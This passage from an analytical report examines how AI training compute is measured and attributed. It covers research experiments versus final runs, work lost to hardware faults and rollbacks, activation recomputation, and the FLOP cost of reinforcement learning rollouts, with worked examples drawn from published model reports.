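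The report's sum explicitly includes pretraining, which took 2.664 million of the hours, a stage for longer texts, and post-training, but excludes earlier research and ablations on the model's design, algorithms and data. If final runs made up the same share of spending at DeepSeek as at one of the companies in the table, the R&D compute behind the model would have cost about $25 million using MiniMax's share, $45 million using Z.ai's, or $58 million using OpenAI's. These figures illustrate how much the omitted work could matter, but they are not estimates of what DeepSeek spent.

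The $5.576 million is still a useful estimate of what a company would pay to repeat the run if it already knew DeepSeek's recipe, had the data ready and made no mistakes. It would be the wrong estimate for a company that had to find the recipe itself.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published more about its compute than most developers, but its categories don't allow the same comparison. Its September 2026 disclosure, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, includes a measure of how the company allocates compute. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report on the disclosure, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Among R&D work done by AI itself, the safety share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they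 exclude the compute for safety classifiers and any work that improves both safety and capabilities.

The figures divide R&D by purpose, so they separate safety experiments from capabilities experiments but group capabilities experiments with the final run of a new Claude model. The other 94% could be nearly all final runs or nearly all experiments. A single week is also too short to be representative, since the result would depend on whether a large run was under way.

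Anthropic's financial figures cover long enough periods but don't break down R&D spending at all. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI treats the whole sum as R&D compute. For the first half of 2026, Downing's figures imply that R&D took more than $4.45 billion, half of the company's compute bill.

Kaplan gave a ceiling of 10^26 operations for most of the 2026 Claude models. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $140 million, or roughly 3% of the $4.45 billion. Anthropic would have to train six or seven models of that size in half a year for final runs to reach a fifth of R&D spending. The true cost per model could be a few times higher, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, some of its models were larger, and reinforcement learning runs at lower utilisation. The calculation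 suggests that final runs are a minority of R&D spending at Anthropic too, but the estimate is too rough for a percentage comparable to OpenAI's 9.6%.

### The case for counting experiments

The simplest argument for including experiments is that the model couldn't have been made without them. Developers run them to improve the model. An Anthropic researcher told Air Street Press that the question in a frontier lab is whether an experiment's answer will make Claude smarter by enough to justify running it, and that results that pass this test go to the people who plan the large runs.

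Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a related point about the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up and that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50% once one allows for the growth in compute for experiments. One version of the calculation uses this equation:

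software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling R&D compute with the same labour (including work by AI) makes progress about 37% faster, and without compute there is no progress, however many researchers a company has. If this is even roughly right, a count limited to final runs leaves out one of the main things companies spend money on.

Experiments can also replace part of a final run. Suppose a developer could train a model in the usual way with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Instead, it uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and finds a method that produces an equally good model with another 2 × 10^25. The developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP either way, but a total that covers only the final run falls by half.

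### The case against

The same example also supports leaving experiments out. Suppose the developer publishes its method, and a second company uses it to train an identical model for 2 × 10^25 FLOP with no experiments of its own. Counting experiments would give the first model a total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 2 × 10^25, while leaving them out would give both 2 × 10^25. Someone who wants to predict what a model can do from its compute should leave experiments out, since they affect the model only through the method, which is the same in both cases.

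Denain and Wu looked for this kind of catching up in their data. A company behind the frontier should be able to learn from the leaders, skip many experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share of compute in final runs fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to test the idea, especially when the ranges are so wide.

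A second objection is that experiments don't update the released model's weights. A developer can delete every small model trained for its ablations, and the released model will work exactly as before. This is a good reason to record experiments separately from weight updates, but it isn't enough by itself to exclude them from the total. Generating training text doesn't update the weights either, and the Commission counts that compute when the text is private.

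It is also hard to decide when a model's experiments began. A scaling test from last month clearly belongs to the new model. An ablation from two years ago may have settled a design choice that every later model inherited. The transformer, the design underlying nearly all large language models, came out of experiments at Google in 2017. If the total includes every experiment the model couldn't have been made without, all of these qualify. That rule has no natural stopping point, so anyone who relies on it has to add one, such as counting only the company's own work over the past year.

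The choice of stopping point affects the result. According to You, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, or about 41% each quarter. At that rate, a year-long window that starts one quarter earlier contains about 29% less spending. If a developer's final runs made up 10% of its R&D spending under a one-quarter lag, they would make up 14% under a two-quarter lag.

### Sharing experiments among models

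Even with a fixed window, most research serves several models. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments in a year and releases three models. Model A comes out first and has a final run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Models B and C follow, with final runs of 3 × 10^25 and 10^25. There are several reasonable ways to divide the experiments among them:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
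| Final run only | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Share in proportion to final runs | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Share equally | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Assign everything to the first release | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |

The last three rows each add up to the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that the developer used. But if a law counted experiments toward a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, two of the models would exceed it under the proportional rule, all three under equal sharing, and only model A under the last rule. Model C's total varies elevenfold depending on the rule.

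Sharing in proportion to final runs is the hardest of these rules to manipulate, but it multiplies every model's compute by the same factor, here four, so it adds no information about how the company's models compare with each other. Equal sharing gives a developer a reason to release more models. With five extra small ones, each model's share of the experiments would fall to 3.75 × 10^25, and A's total would drop to 9.75 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Under the rule that assigns everything to the first release, the developer could release a tiny model before A and assign all the research compute to it.

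Taken literally, the argument from necessity implies another rule. Each of the three models depended on all of the research, so each total should include all 3 × 10^26 FLOP of it. The totals would be 3.6, 3.3 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which add up to 10^27, two and a half times what the developer used. That may be acceptable to someone who asks what it would take to build one of these models from nothing, but the totals can't be added together to measure an industry's compute.

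Developers could avoid some of this guesswork by tagging each experiment with the model it was meant for and using a rule to divide only the general research. Proposals for record-keeping don't seem to include such tags yet. Even the detailed logs that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes would record an R&D job's owner, chips, code and data, but not the model it served. A tag written before the experiment can also turn out to be wrong, because an idea tested for one model often ends up in the next.

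Reporting R&D compute for the whole company, alongside the compute for each model's final run, avoids dividing the R&D compute among models. Readers could then see that a developer used 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and that model C's own training took 10^25 FLOP, without accepting anyone's view of how much of the research belonged to C.

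## How is work lost to failures and restarts counted?

A developer who leaves experiments out of a model's total still has to decide what to do about the parts of the final run that went wrong. Large runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and in that time chips break, networks fail and the model itself can become unstable. The AI developer Reflection published unusually full records of this in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, and its pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Only 77% of that time went into training steps that the finished model depends on. (A step is one round of processing a batch of text and updating the weights.)

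Lost time isn't the same as lost operations, because in some cases the chips were doing nothing:

| Loss | What happens | Operations performed | What remains in the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | A fault stops the job, and the chips wait until it restarts | Almost none | Nothing |
| Repeated steps | The job resumes from the last saved copy and redoes the steps since then | Real, and performed twice | One of the two attempts |
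| Discarded steps | The model's prediction error shoots up, and the developer returns to a point before the trouble | Real | Nothing |
| Abandoned run | The developer gives up and starts again from fresh random weights | Real, possibly a whole run's worth | Nothing |

Idle chips cost money but add no FLOP. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 chips, describes a job whose automatic restarts failed for hours. Nobody had renewed the chips' licences after a hardware replacement, so the job couldn't get the 60 machines it needed.

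### Steps repeated after a fault

Developers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, which are complete copies of the training state. A fault is about equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. If the developer saves every K steps and a fault occurs every M steps on average, then:

share of steps repeated = K ÷ 2M

Reflection saved a checkpoint of Beam every 250 steps, so a fault lost 125 steps of work on average. Each step processed about 50 million tokens, so training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 473,000 steps. The job restarted 103 times, or once every 4,600 steps, which means the repeated steps equaled about 2.7% of the run. By the formula 6ND, Beam's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the repeated steps added roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP. This is an estimate, since Reflection changed the checkpoint interval during the run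 and some restarts may have been deliberate.

At about three seconds a step, 125 steps take a little over six minutes. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, and the chips then took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of their usual speed. A typical fault therefore wasted more chip time through idling and slow running than through repeated arithmetic.

Faults become more frequent as clusters grow. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that BLOOM, which trained on 384 chips, had one or two chip failures a week. Meta's OPT-175B trained on 992 chips, and *OPT* (2022) lists at least 35 manual restarts over two months, plus an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. While Llama 3 was training on 16,384 chips, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures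 reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

At 100,000 chips, they expect a failure about every 30 minutes. A run of that size that saved a checkpoint about every 13 minutes, as Beam did, would repeat roughly a fifth of its work. Developers can reduce this by saving more often, if their storage and network can keep up. One of Beam's pretraining checkpoints took up 7.7 terabytes. In Beam's later reinforcement learning run, Reflection saved every two steps, so it could lose at most two steps when the training job failed.

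### Steps discarded after the loss diverges

A training run can go wrong even when the hardware works perfectly. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, normally falls slowly, but sometimes it jumps. It may recover within a few steps, or the model may stay damaged. When OPT-175B's loss diverged, Meta restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

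Going back to an earlier checkpoint is still common. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was pretrained for 450,000 steps. When the loss jumped, the team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it went back further than the usual 250-step interval, once by 4,217 steps. Those rollbacks discarded at least 10,000 steps, or about 2% of the run. They would have discarded 36% if each had been as deep as the deepest in its phase of training, so the real share is probably well below that.

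The number of restarts is a poor guide to the compute lost. Near step 199,540, the training loss kept jumping when the job restarted from a checkpoint about 40 steps earlier, and the team got past the problem only by returning to step 196,000. That one rollback discarded about 3,500 steps. Soon afterwards, the job restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 because the loss kept jumping about 20 steps later. If each attempt stopped soon after the jump, together they used only about a thousand steps.

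Similar models can also lose very different amounts of work to rollbacks. The team trained its models with 3.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same 22-trillion-token text dataset for the same number of steps. The smaller model needed one rollback, of 453 steps, while the larger needed 43, the deepest of which discarded 22,124 steps, or 2% of the run. Counting discarded steps would raise the larger model's total because its training was less stable, which is no reason to expect it to be more capable.

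Other developers avoid rollbacks or use them sparingly. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same institute, describes rolling back only when the loss stayed high for many steps, since brief jumps often corrected themselves. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on Ling, a model with about 300 billion parameters, describes skipping the affected update and putting its data back into later batches. This loses operations even without a rollback, because the chips have to process the skipped batch's data again.

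Some runs needed no rollback for instability. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports no loss spikes during pretraining, which its developers attribute partly to how they scaled the signals passing between layers. The run may still have had hardware faults. In *BioMatrix* (2026), a much smaller project that continued training existing models on biological data, the loss jumped several times but recovered without intervention. Tests on held-out data before and after each prominent jump found no meaningful damage.

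### Why the two estimates disagree

A 6ND estimate normally takes D from the finished model's training record, which lists each step once and so leaves out repeated and discarded steps. Idle time has no effect on the result. A hardware estimate starts from chip-hours, which include all three. How much of this loss the final estimate includes depends on the utilisation figure and the period that figure covers.

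Reflection gives two utilisation figures for Beam's pretraining. Utilisation was 21% once the job was running steadily, and 18% on average over all the steps it executed, including the slow ones after restarts. At the chips' peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the possible estimates are:

| Method | Estimate in FLOP | Compared with 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count, 6ND | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Hardware, all 21.9 days at 21% | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
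| Hardware, all 21.9 days at 18% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| Hardware, 77% of the 21.9 days at 18% | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 |

Adding the repeated steps to the operation count gives about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The two largest hardware estimates are much higher, mostly because they count idle chips as working. The 21.9 days include 1.7 days when Reflection was using the cluster for something else.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so they probably differed more than twofold for some models. The comparison doesn't show which method usually gave the higher figure, or why.

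Repeated steps can't explain much of a gap that size, since they came to about 3% for Beam. Idle time could explain more. Treating all of Beam's 21.9 days as productive raises a hardware estimate by 30%. But there are several other possible causes:

- The utilisation figure may come from the run's best hours, as Beam's 21% does, or may simply be a guess.
- The estimate may assume the wrong number format.
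- The chip-hours may cover evaluations or post-training, while D covers only pretraining.
- The operation count may leave out attention, which matters for models that trained on very long texts.

The first two can raise or lower a hardware estimate, so the estimate isn't a reliable upper bound on a model's compute, although Erben and colleagues suggest using it as one.

They also propose that regulators take the geometric mean of the two estimates. For an average model, each estimate would be within about 18% of that mean. This makes sense when nobody knows which estimate is wrong. For Beam, the mean of 3.3 and 4.7 × 10^24 is about 4 × 10^24, which still includes many operations that the chips never performed. It would be better to ask the developer how long the chips were idle.

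Close agreement between the methods can also be misleading, because developers often calculate utilisation from 6ND, as Reflection did. If Reflection had divided 3.3 × 10^24 by the most computation its chips could have done in 21.9 days, it would have got a utilisation of about 13%. Putting 13% back into the hardware formula returns 3.3 × 10^24, whatever happened during the run. An independent check needs a utilisation figure that doesn't come from 6ND, such as one measured by counters on the chips.

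### Recomputed activations

Chips also repeat work in normal training, because developers often recompute activations to save memory. Full recomputation raises the work from 6N to 8N operations per token.

Model FLOP utilisation counts only the 6N operations that training requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts recomputation. With full recomputation, a run with 30% model utilisation has 40% hardware utilisation. Only the 30% figure belongs in the hardware formula.

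There is no standard correction for recomputation because practice varies so much. *K2-V2* reports recomputing every layer during pretraining. *K2-Horizon*, from the same institute, reports recomputing only some of the activations for its largest model. Reflection used no recomputation in Beam's pretraining but full recomputation in its reinforcement learning on long texts. Relative to 6ND, full recomputation adds about twelve times as many operations as Beam's repeated steps did, so it is more important for an outsider to find out about recomputation than about repeated steps.

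The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, like the European Commission's guidelines, leaves recomputation out of the total. A developer whose chips had more memory could store the activations instead and end up with essentially the same model. The same reasoning applies to steps repeated after a hardware fault, since a developer whose chips never failed would have performed them once. The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, so whether to count Beam's 2.7% hardly matters.

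The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. But developers still learn from them. After failed restarts near step 199,540, the *K2-Horizon* team found that it had to go back further, and Meta lowered OPT-175B's learning rate after seeing the loss diverge. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers learn from discarded branches but still exclude them, because they regard the lessons as part of the field's general progress, like insights from earlier research. That is reasonable for a model's own total, but it would be a poor way to measure how much compute a company used, since the chips still ran the discarded steps.

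### One run or several?

If restarts don't count, the compute total depends on what qualifies as a restart. Developers' logs don't reliably settle this, because a new log entry can be a continuation of the same training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), the report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes a pretraining run that ended at step 3,009. The last checkpoint was unreadable, so the next run, which used supervised training, resumed from step 2,909 and continued to step 5,184. The developers released the weights from step 5,161.

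The chips performed 5,284 steps, and the released weights depend on 5,161 of them. The other 123 steps, equal to 2.4% of the 5,161, are the 100 repeated steps and 23 steps after the released checkpoint. Adding the final step numbers of the two logs gives 8,193 steps, which counts most of the first run twice.

The pretraining of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* counts as one run in a compute total, though it looks even more like two. After 210,000 steps the team changed the data mixture, reset the step counter and discarded the optimizer state (the running averages that help determine each update). It kept the weights and trained them for another 240,000 steps. The finished weights therefore come from both phases, and counting only the second would leave out 47% of the tokens the model was trained on.

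A failed run becomes an experiment when none of its weights carry over into the released model. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and finds 60% of the way through that the learning rate was too high. If it returns to the halfway point and finishes from there, it will have used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 2 × 10^25 contributed to the final weights. If it starts again from random weights, it will have used 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model's own total is still 2 × 10^25. The abandoned 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is then an experiment because it produced only knowledge about the learning rate, even though the developer meant it to produce the released model.

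A developer could also complete three such runs with different settings and release the best model. The 4 × 10^25 FLOP used by the two rejected runs belongs with the company's R&D compute because, like planned experiments, those runs only helped the developer find the right settings. This is true even though neither run failed and having three models to choose from probably improved the released one.

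## How is reinforcement learning counted, and how large is it?

Reinforcement learning also discards work, but does so by design. The model attempts each problem many times, and the developer may train on only some of the attempts. The formula 6ND covers the compute for training but not for generating any of the attempts, so reinforcement learning needs its own formula.

### What happens in one step

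*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings for a typical run, in which DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. These 512 answers are called rollouts.

Each rollout then gets a score. A simple program can compare a math answer with the known one or run tests on code. Where no such check exists, another model may grade the answer, which adds that model's forward passes to the compute used.

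Finally, the developer updates the weights. The most common methods compare each rollout's score with the average for the same question. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

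### The cost per token

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N operations, where N is again the number of active parameters. Learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, or 6N. The learning step needs a new forward pass because the backward pass uses intermediate results that the chips don't keep during generation. If the developer trains on every rollout once, the total is:

C = 8N × number of rollout tokens

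Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use this formula to compare ways of dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They count the tokens in both the question and the answer, because the model processes both.

If the developer trains on only a fraction f of the tokens, it has to generate 1/f tokens for each one it uses. The cost per trained token becomes:

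(2/f + 6)N

Some developers also keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalise the model being trained for drifting too far from it. The reference model processes each trained token once, which adds 2N per token. DeepSeek used one in its 32-billion-parameter run and replaced it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues left out the reference model in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), as several large training projects had done.

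| Share of tokens used, f | Cost per trained token | With a reference model | Generation's share, without a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8N | 10N | 25% |
| Half | 10N | 12N | 40% |
| A quarter | 14N | 16N | 57% |
| A tenth | 26N | 28N | 77% |

Generation takes more compute than learning once f falls below a third. Developers rarely publish f, and it depends on how they handle questions that teach the model nothing. Khatri and colleagues dropped these questions from each batch after generating the answers. DAPO also drops them, then generates answers to more questions until the batch is full. Song and colleagues kept everything in the batch, so the chips performed the full 6N operations per token even on wrong answers, which had no weight in the update. In the formula, f therefore has to be the share of tokens that went through the learning step, whether or not the model learned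 from them.

Developers can also avoid some of the waste. Khatri and colleagues stopped using a question once the model had answered it correctly at least 90% of the time, which saved the compute needed to generate more answers to it.

If the developer trains on the same rollouts more than once, each extra pass adds another 6N to the formula. The formula also omits attention, which matters because reasoning models write long answers. Under Kaplan and colleagues' correction, attention over 32,768 tokens adds about 17% for a model of width 16,000 and about 68% for one of width 4,000.

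### Is generation training or inference?

When a model generates a rollout, the chips do the same work as when it answers a user. Khatri and colleagues ran generation on separate chips, with software designed for serving models. Someone who classifies compute by the type of operation could reasonably treat generation as inference and count only the 6N as training compute.

Counting only the learning would leave out almost all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Its network suggested moves for a position, a search explored where they might lead, and the network then learned to predict the better moves the search had found. The search took about 540 times as much compute as the learning because it ran the network many times before each move. If learning from a position took as much compute as three forward passes, the search took the equivalent of about 1,600. A language model needs only one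 forward pass for each token it writes, so when it trains on every rollout, generation takes only a third as much compute as learning.

Erben and colleagues count the search because the games were much less useful to other programs. This argument is weaker for language models, because a good solution to a mathematics problem can teach almost any model. Partway through R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model answer a large set of questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It used them to train R1 and to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

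A better reason to count rollouts is that the developer generates them to train the model. This reason also excludes the same operations when they serve another purpose. Forward passes run to test the model on a benchmark count as evaluation. If the developer trains on answers the model has already given to paying customers, the model would have generated those answers anyway, so training adds only the 6N operations per token.

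By the same reasoning, discarded rollouts should count. A developer can't tell which answers are worth training on until the model has written them and something has scored them, so generating the rejects is part of finding the good ones. The European Commission also counts discarded samples of private synthetic data. The developer gains nothing from rollouts lost in a crash, so they are better treated like the steps that a pretraining run repeats after a fault.

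Whether generation is counted can decide whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters has had 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining. The developer then generates 6 trillion rollout tokens and trains the model on half of them. The learning step takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Adding generation brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25.

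### Why the share is larger in chip-hours

Generation uses chips inefficiently. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. When the chip is generating only one answer, this takes much longer than the arithmetic. In pretraining, the chip reads the weights once and applies them to thousands of tokens together. Developers reduce the problem by generating many answers at once, but the answers differ in length, and a few long ones can delay the whole batch.

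Khatri and colleagues tested a way to reduce the waiting. The generating chips produce answers continuously and load new weights as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer. The model reached about the same final performance as with the standard method, but training took less chip time.

Lower utilisation raises reinforcement learning's share when operations are converted to chip-hours:

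ratio in chip-hours = ratio in FLOP × (pretraining utilisation ÷ reinforcement learning utilisation)

The main utilisation ranges that Denain and Wu assume have geometric means of 10% for reinforcement learning and 23% for pretraining. At those rates, reinforcement learning that takes 10% of a model's operations takes about 20% of its chip-hours. Percentages in the two units therefore can't be compared directly, but published figures often don't make clear which unit they use.

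### How large is it?

Before late 2024, post-training usually used too little compute to matter. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took an estimated 1% or so of the compute used for pretraining. Even for R1, DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset had only about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. Training on it two or three times would have taken 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the base model's pretraining compute.

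The change began with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI previewed in September 2024. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that GPT-4o was o1's base model, so both parts of the comparison are uncertain.

OpenAI showed a graph of scores on a mathematics competition against training compute, with o3, the successor to o1, at ten times o1's compute. The graph didn't show which kind of training compute it measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that it was reasoning training alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that compute included pretraining.

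#### DeepSeek-R1: a fifth or a twentieth?

R1 is the best-documented case, and the estimates of its share have changed a lot. Soon after its release, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning had generated about 2 trillion tokens and taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This was about 20% of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the base model. The 8N formula gives almost the same result, since R1 has 37 billion active parameters:

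8 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

DeepSeek later published its own costs in hours on H800 chips. The table compares them with the 2.664 million hours that V3's pretraining took.

| Work | H800-hours | Relative to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.5% |

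R1-Zero was an earlier model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base weights rather than from R1-Zero's, so R1's final run includes only pretraining and the 41,000 hours. The 5.5% figure is better for the whole project, although it still excludes preparatory experiments on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues give R1-Zero's share as 3.75% of pretraining "compute", but they also compare chip-hours.

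Erdil's 20% is a ratio of operations. The difference in units should have made it lower than DeepSeek's figure, but it is higher. The hardware formula shows that his estimate was too high. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives the peak speed of DeepSeek's chips as 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit format. At that speed, 147,000 hours allow at most 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so Erdil's 6 × 10^23 would need 76% utilisation, compared with about 23% in V3's pretraining. At 10% utilisation, the whole project would have taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.6% of V3's pretraining.

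The true share may be even lower. R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps. If DeepSeek used the same batch size as for the 32-billion-parameter model, 10,000 steps would have produced about 5 million rollouts. At 6,000 tokens each, roughly the average for the mathematics examples in R1's fine-tuning data, that is 31 billion tokens, far fewer than 2 trillion. Including the reference model's computation, this would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of pretraining compute. Utilisation would then be about 2%, which is low but within the 1 to 10% range that Denain and Wu use in their appendix. The batch size and rollout length are guesses, but under these assumptions 3.8% of the chip-hours could account for less than 1% of the operations.

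#### Other models

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning, about as many hours as the whole R1 project. Epoch AI estimates this at around 10^23 FLOP. That is below 1% of pretraining compute, because Nvidia built the model from Llama 3.1 405B, which took far more compute to pretrain than V3. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, at the bottom of the range, had 90 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. This comes to about 460 million tokens if the average answer was 10,000 tokens long. Epoch AI used 6N FLOP per token to get 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and 8N gives 5 × 10^19. Both figures are less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Both models first learned from reasoning examples that other models had written, so they had less left to learn through reinforcement learning.

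Reports of the largest reinforcement learning runs are vague. xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as on the scale of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues compare the increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 with the more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3. Neither description gives a FLOP figure, and "scale" could refer to the number of chips. DeepSeek was more specific about V3.2, released in December 2025, reporting that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

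| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Unit | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Probably under 10% | FLOP | Outside estimate |
| R1, whole project | 5.5% | Chip-hours | Developer |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | FLOP | Outside estimate from the developer's chip-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | FLOP | Outside estimate from the developer's settings |
| Grok 4 | Similar scale | Not stated | Developer |
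| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10%, all post-training | Cost | Developer |

In 2025, Epoch AI expected reasoning compute to rise rapidly. If it kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning seems to have grown more slowly. At tenfold every four months, the 5.5% for R1 would have passed 100% by the middle of 2025, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have described that as "more than 10%" in December. But the American companies had more compute than DeepSeek, so their percentages may well have risen faster.

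The 2026 disclosures don't show how much of training compute is reinforcement learning. Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models covers pretraining and post-training together, so reinforcement learning could have been 10% of a model's total or 50%. An outsider who applies 6ND to pretraining alone would underestimate the total by about 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

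### How far more compute helps

Whether reinforcement learning's share keeps growing depends partly on what developers get for the extra compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly on mathematics problems. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of new problems the model solves after C units of compute, R₀ is its starting score, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the values in some of their fits, the model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Doubling the compute again, to eight times C_mid, adds less than 5% of the possible gain.

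They tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. But the ceiling applies only to a given model, set of training problems and method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A developer that reaches a ceiling can therefore keep improving performance by changing the method, the model or the training problems.

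In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both curves to the results, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The two curves were almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the version also trained on code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.

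Meta reported steady gains of the simpler kind for Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026. The two curves look alike until late in training, so developers can't tell from such results how close a model is to its ceiling. The results give them a reason to keep adding compute, but no way to judge how much more would be worthwhile.

### Tools and simulated environments

Many newer models learn partly by searching the web, running programs, or working through tasks on a simulated computer. Ordinary processors (CPUs) do much of this work, and the usual FLOP estimates leave it out.

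The omission is tiny in terms of operations. A processor core performs perhaps 10^11 operations per second at best, so 10,000 cores at full speed would add about as much as one H100 at its peak. The total would be almost the same even under a law that counts integer operations, as California's does. The effect on time and money can be much larger. If a test takes ten minutes to run, the chips generating that rollout may sit idle until it finishes, which lowers their utilisation. A hardware estimate that assumes normal utilisation would then count the idle time as arithmetic.

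Tools also give the model more text to process. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens while fixing a bug, and its tools return 40,000 tokens of files and error messages. Developers don't usually train the model to predict the returned text, but that text still goes through the forward and backward passes, just as the question does. The 8N formula therefore applies to all 50,000 tokens, and counting only the tokens the model wrote gives a fifth of the correct total.

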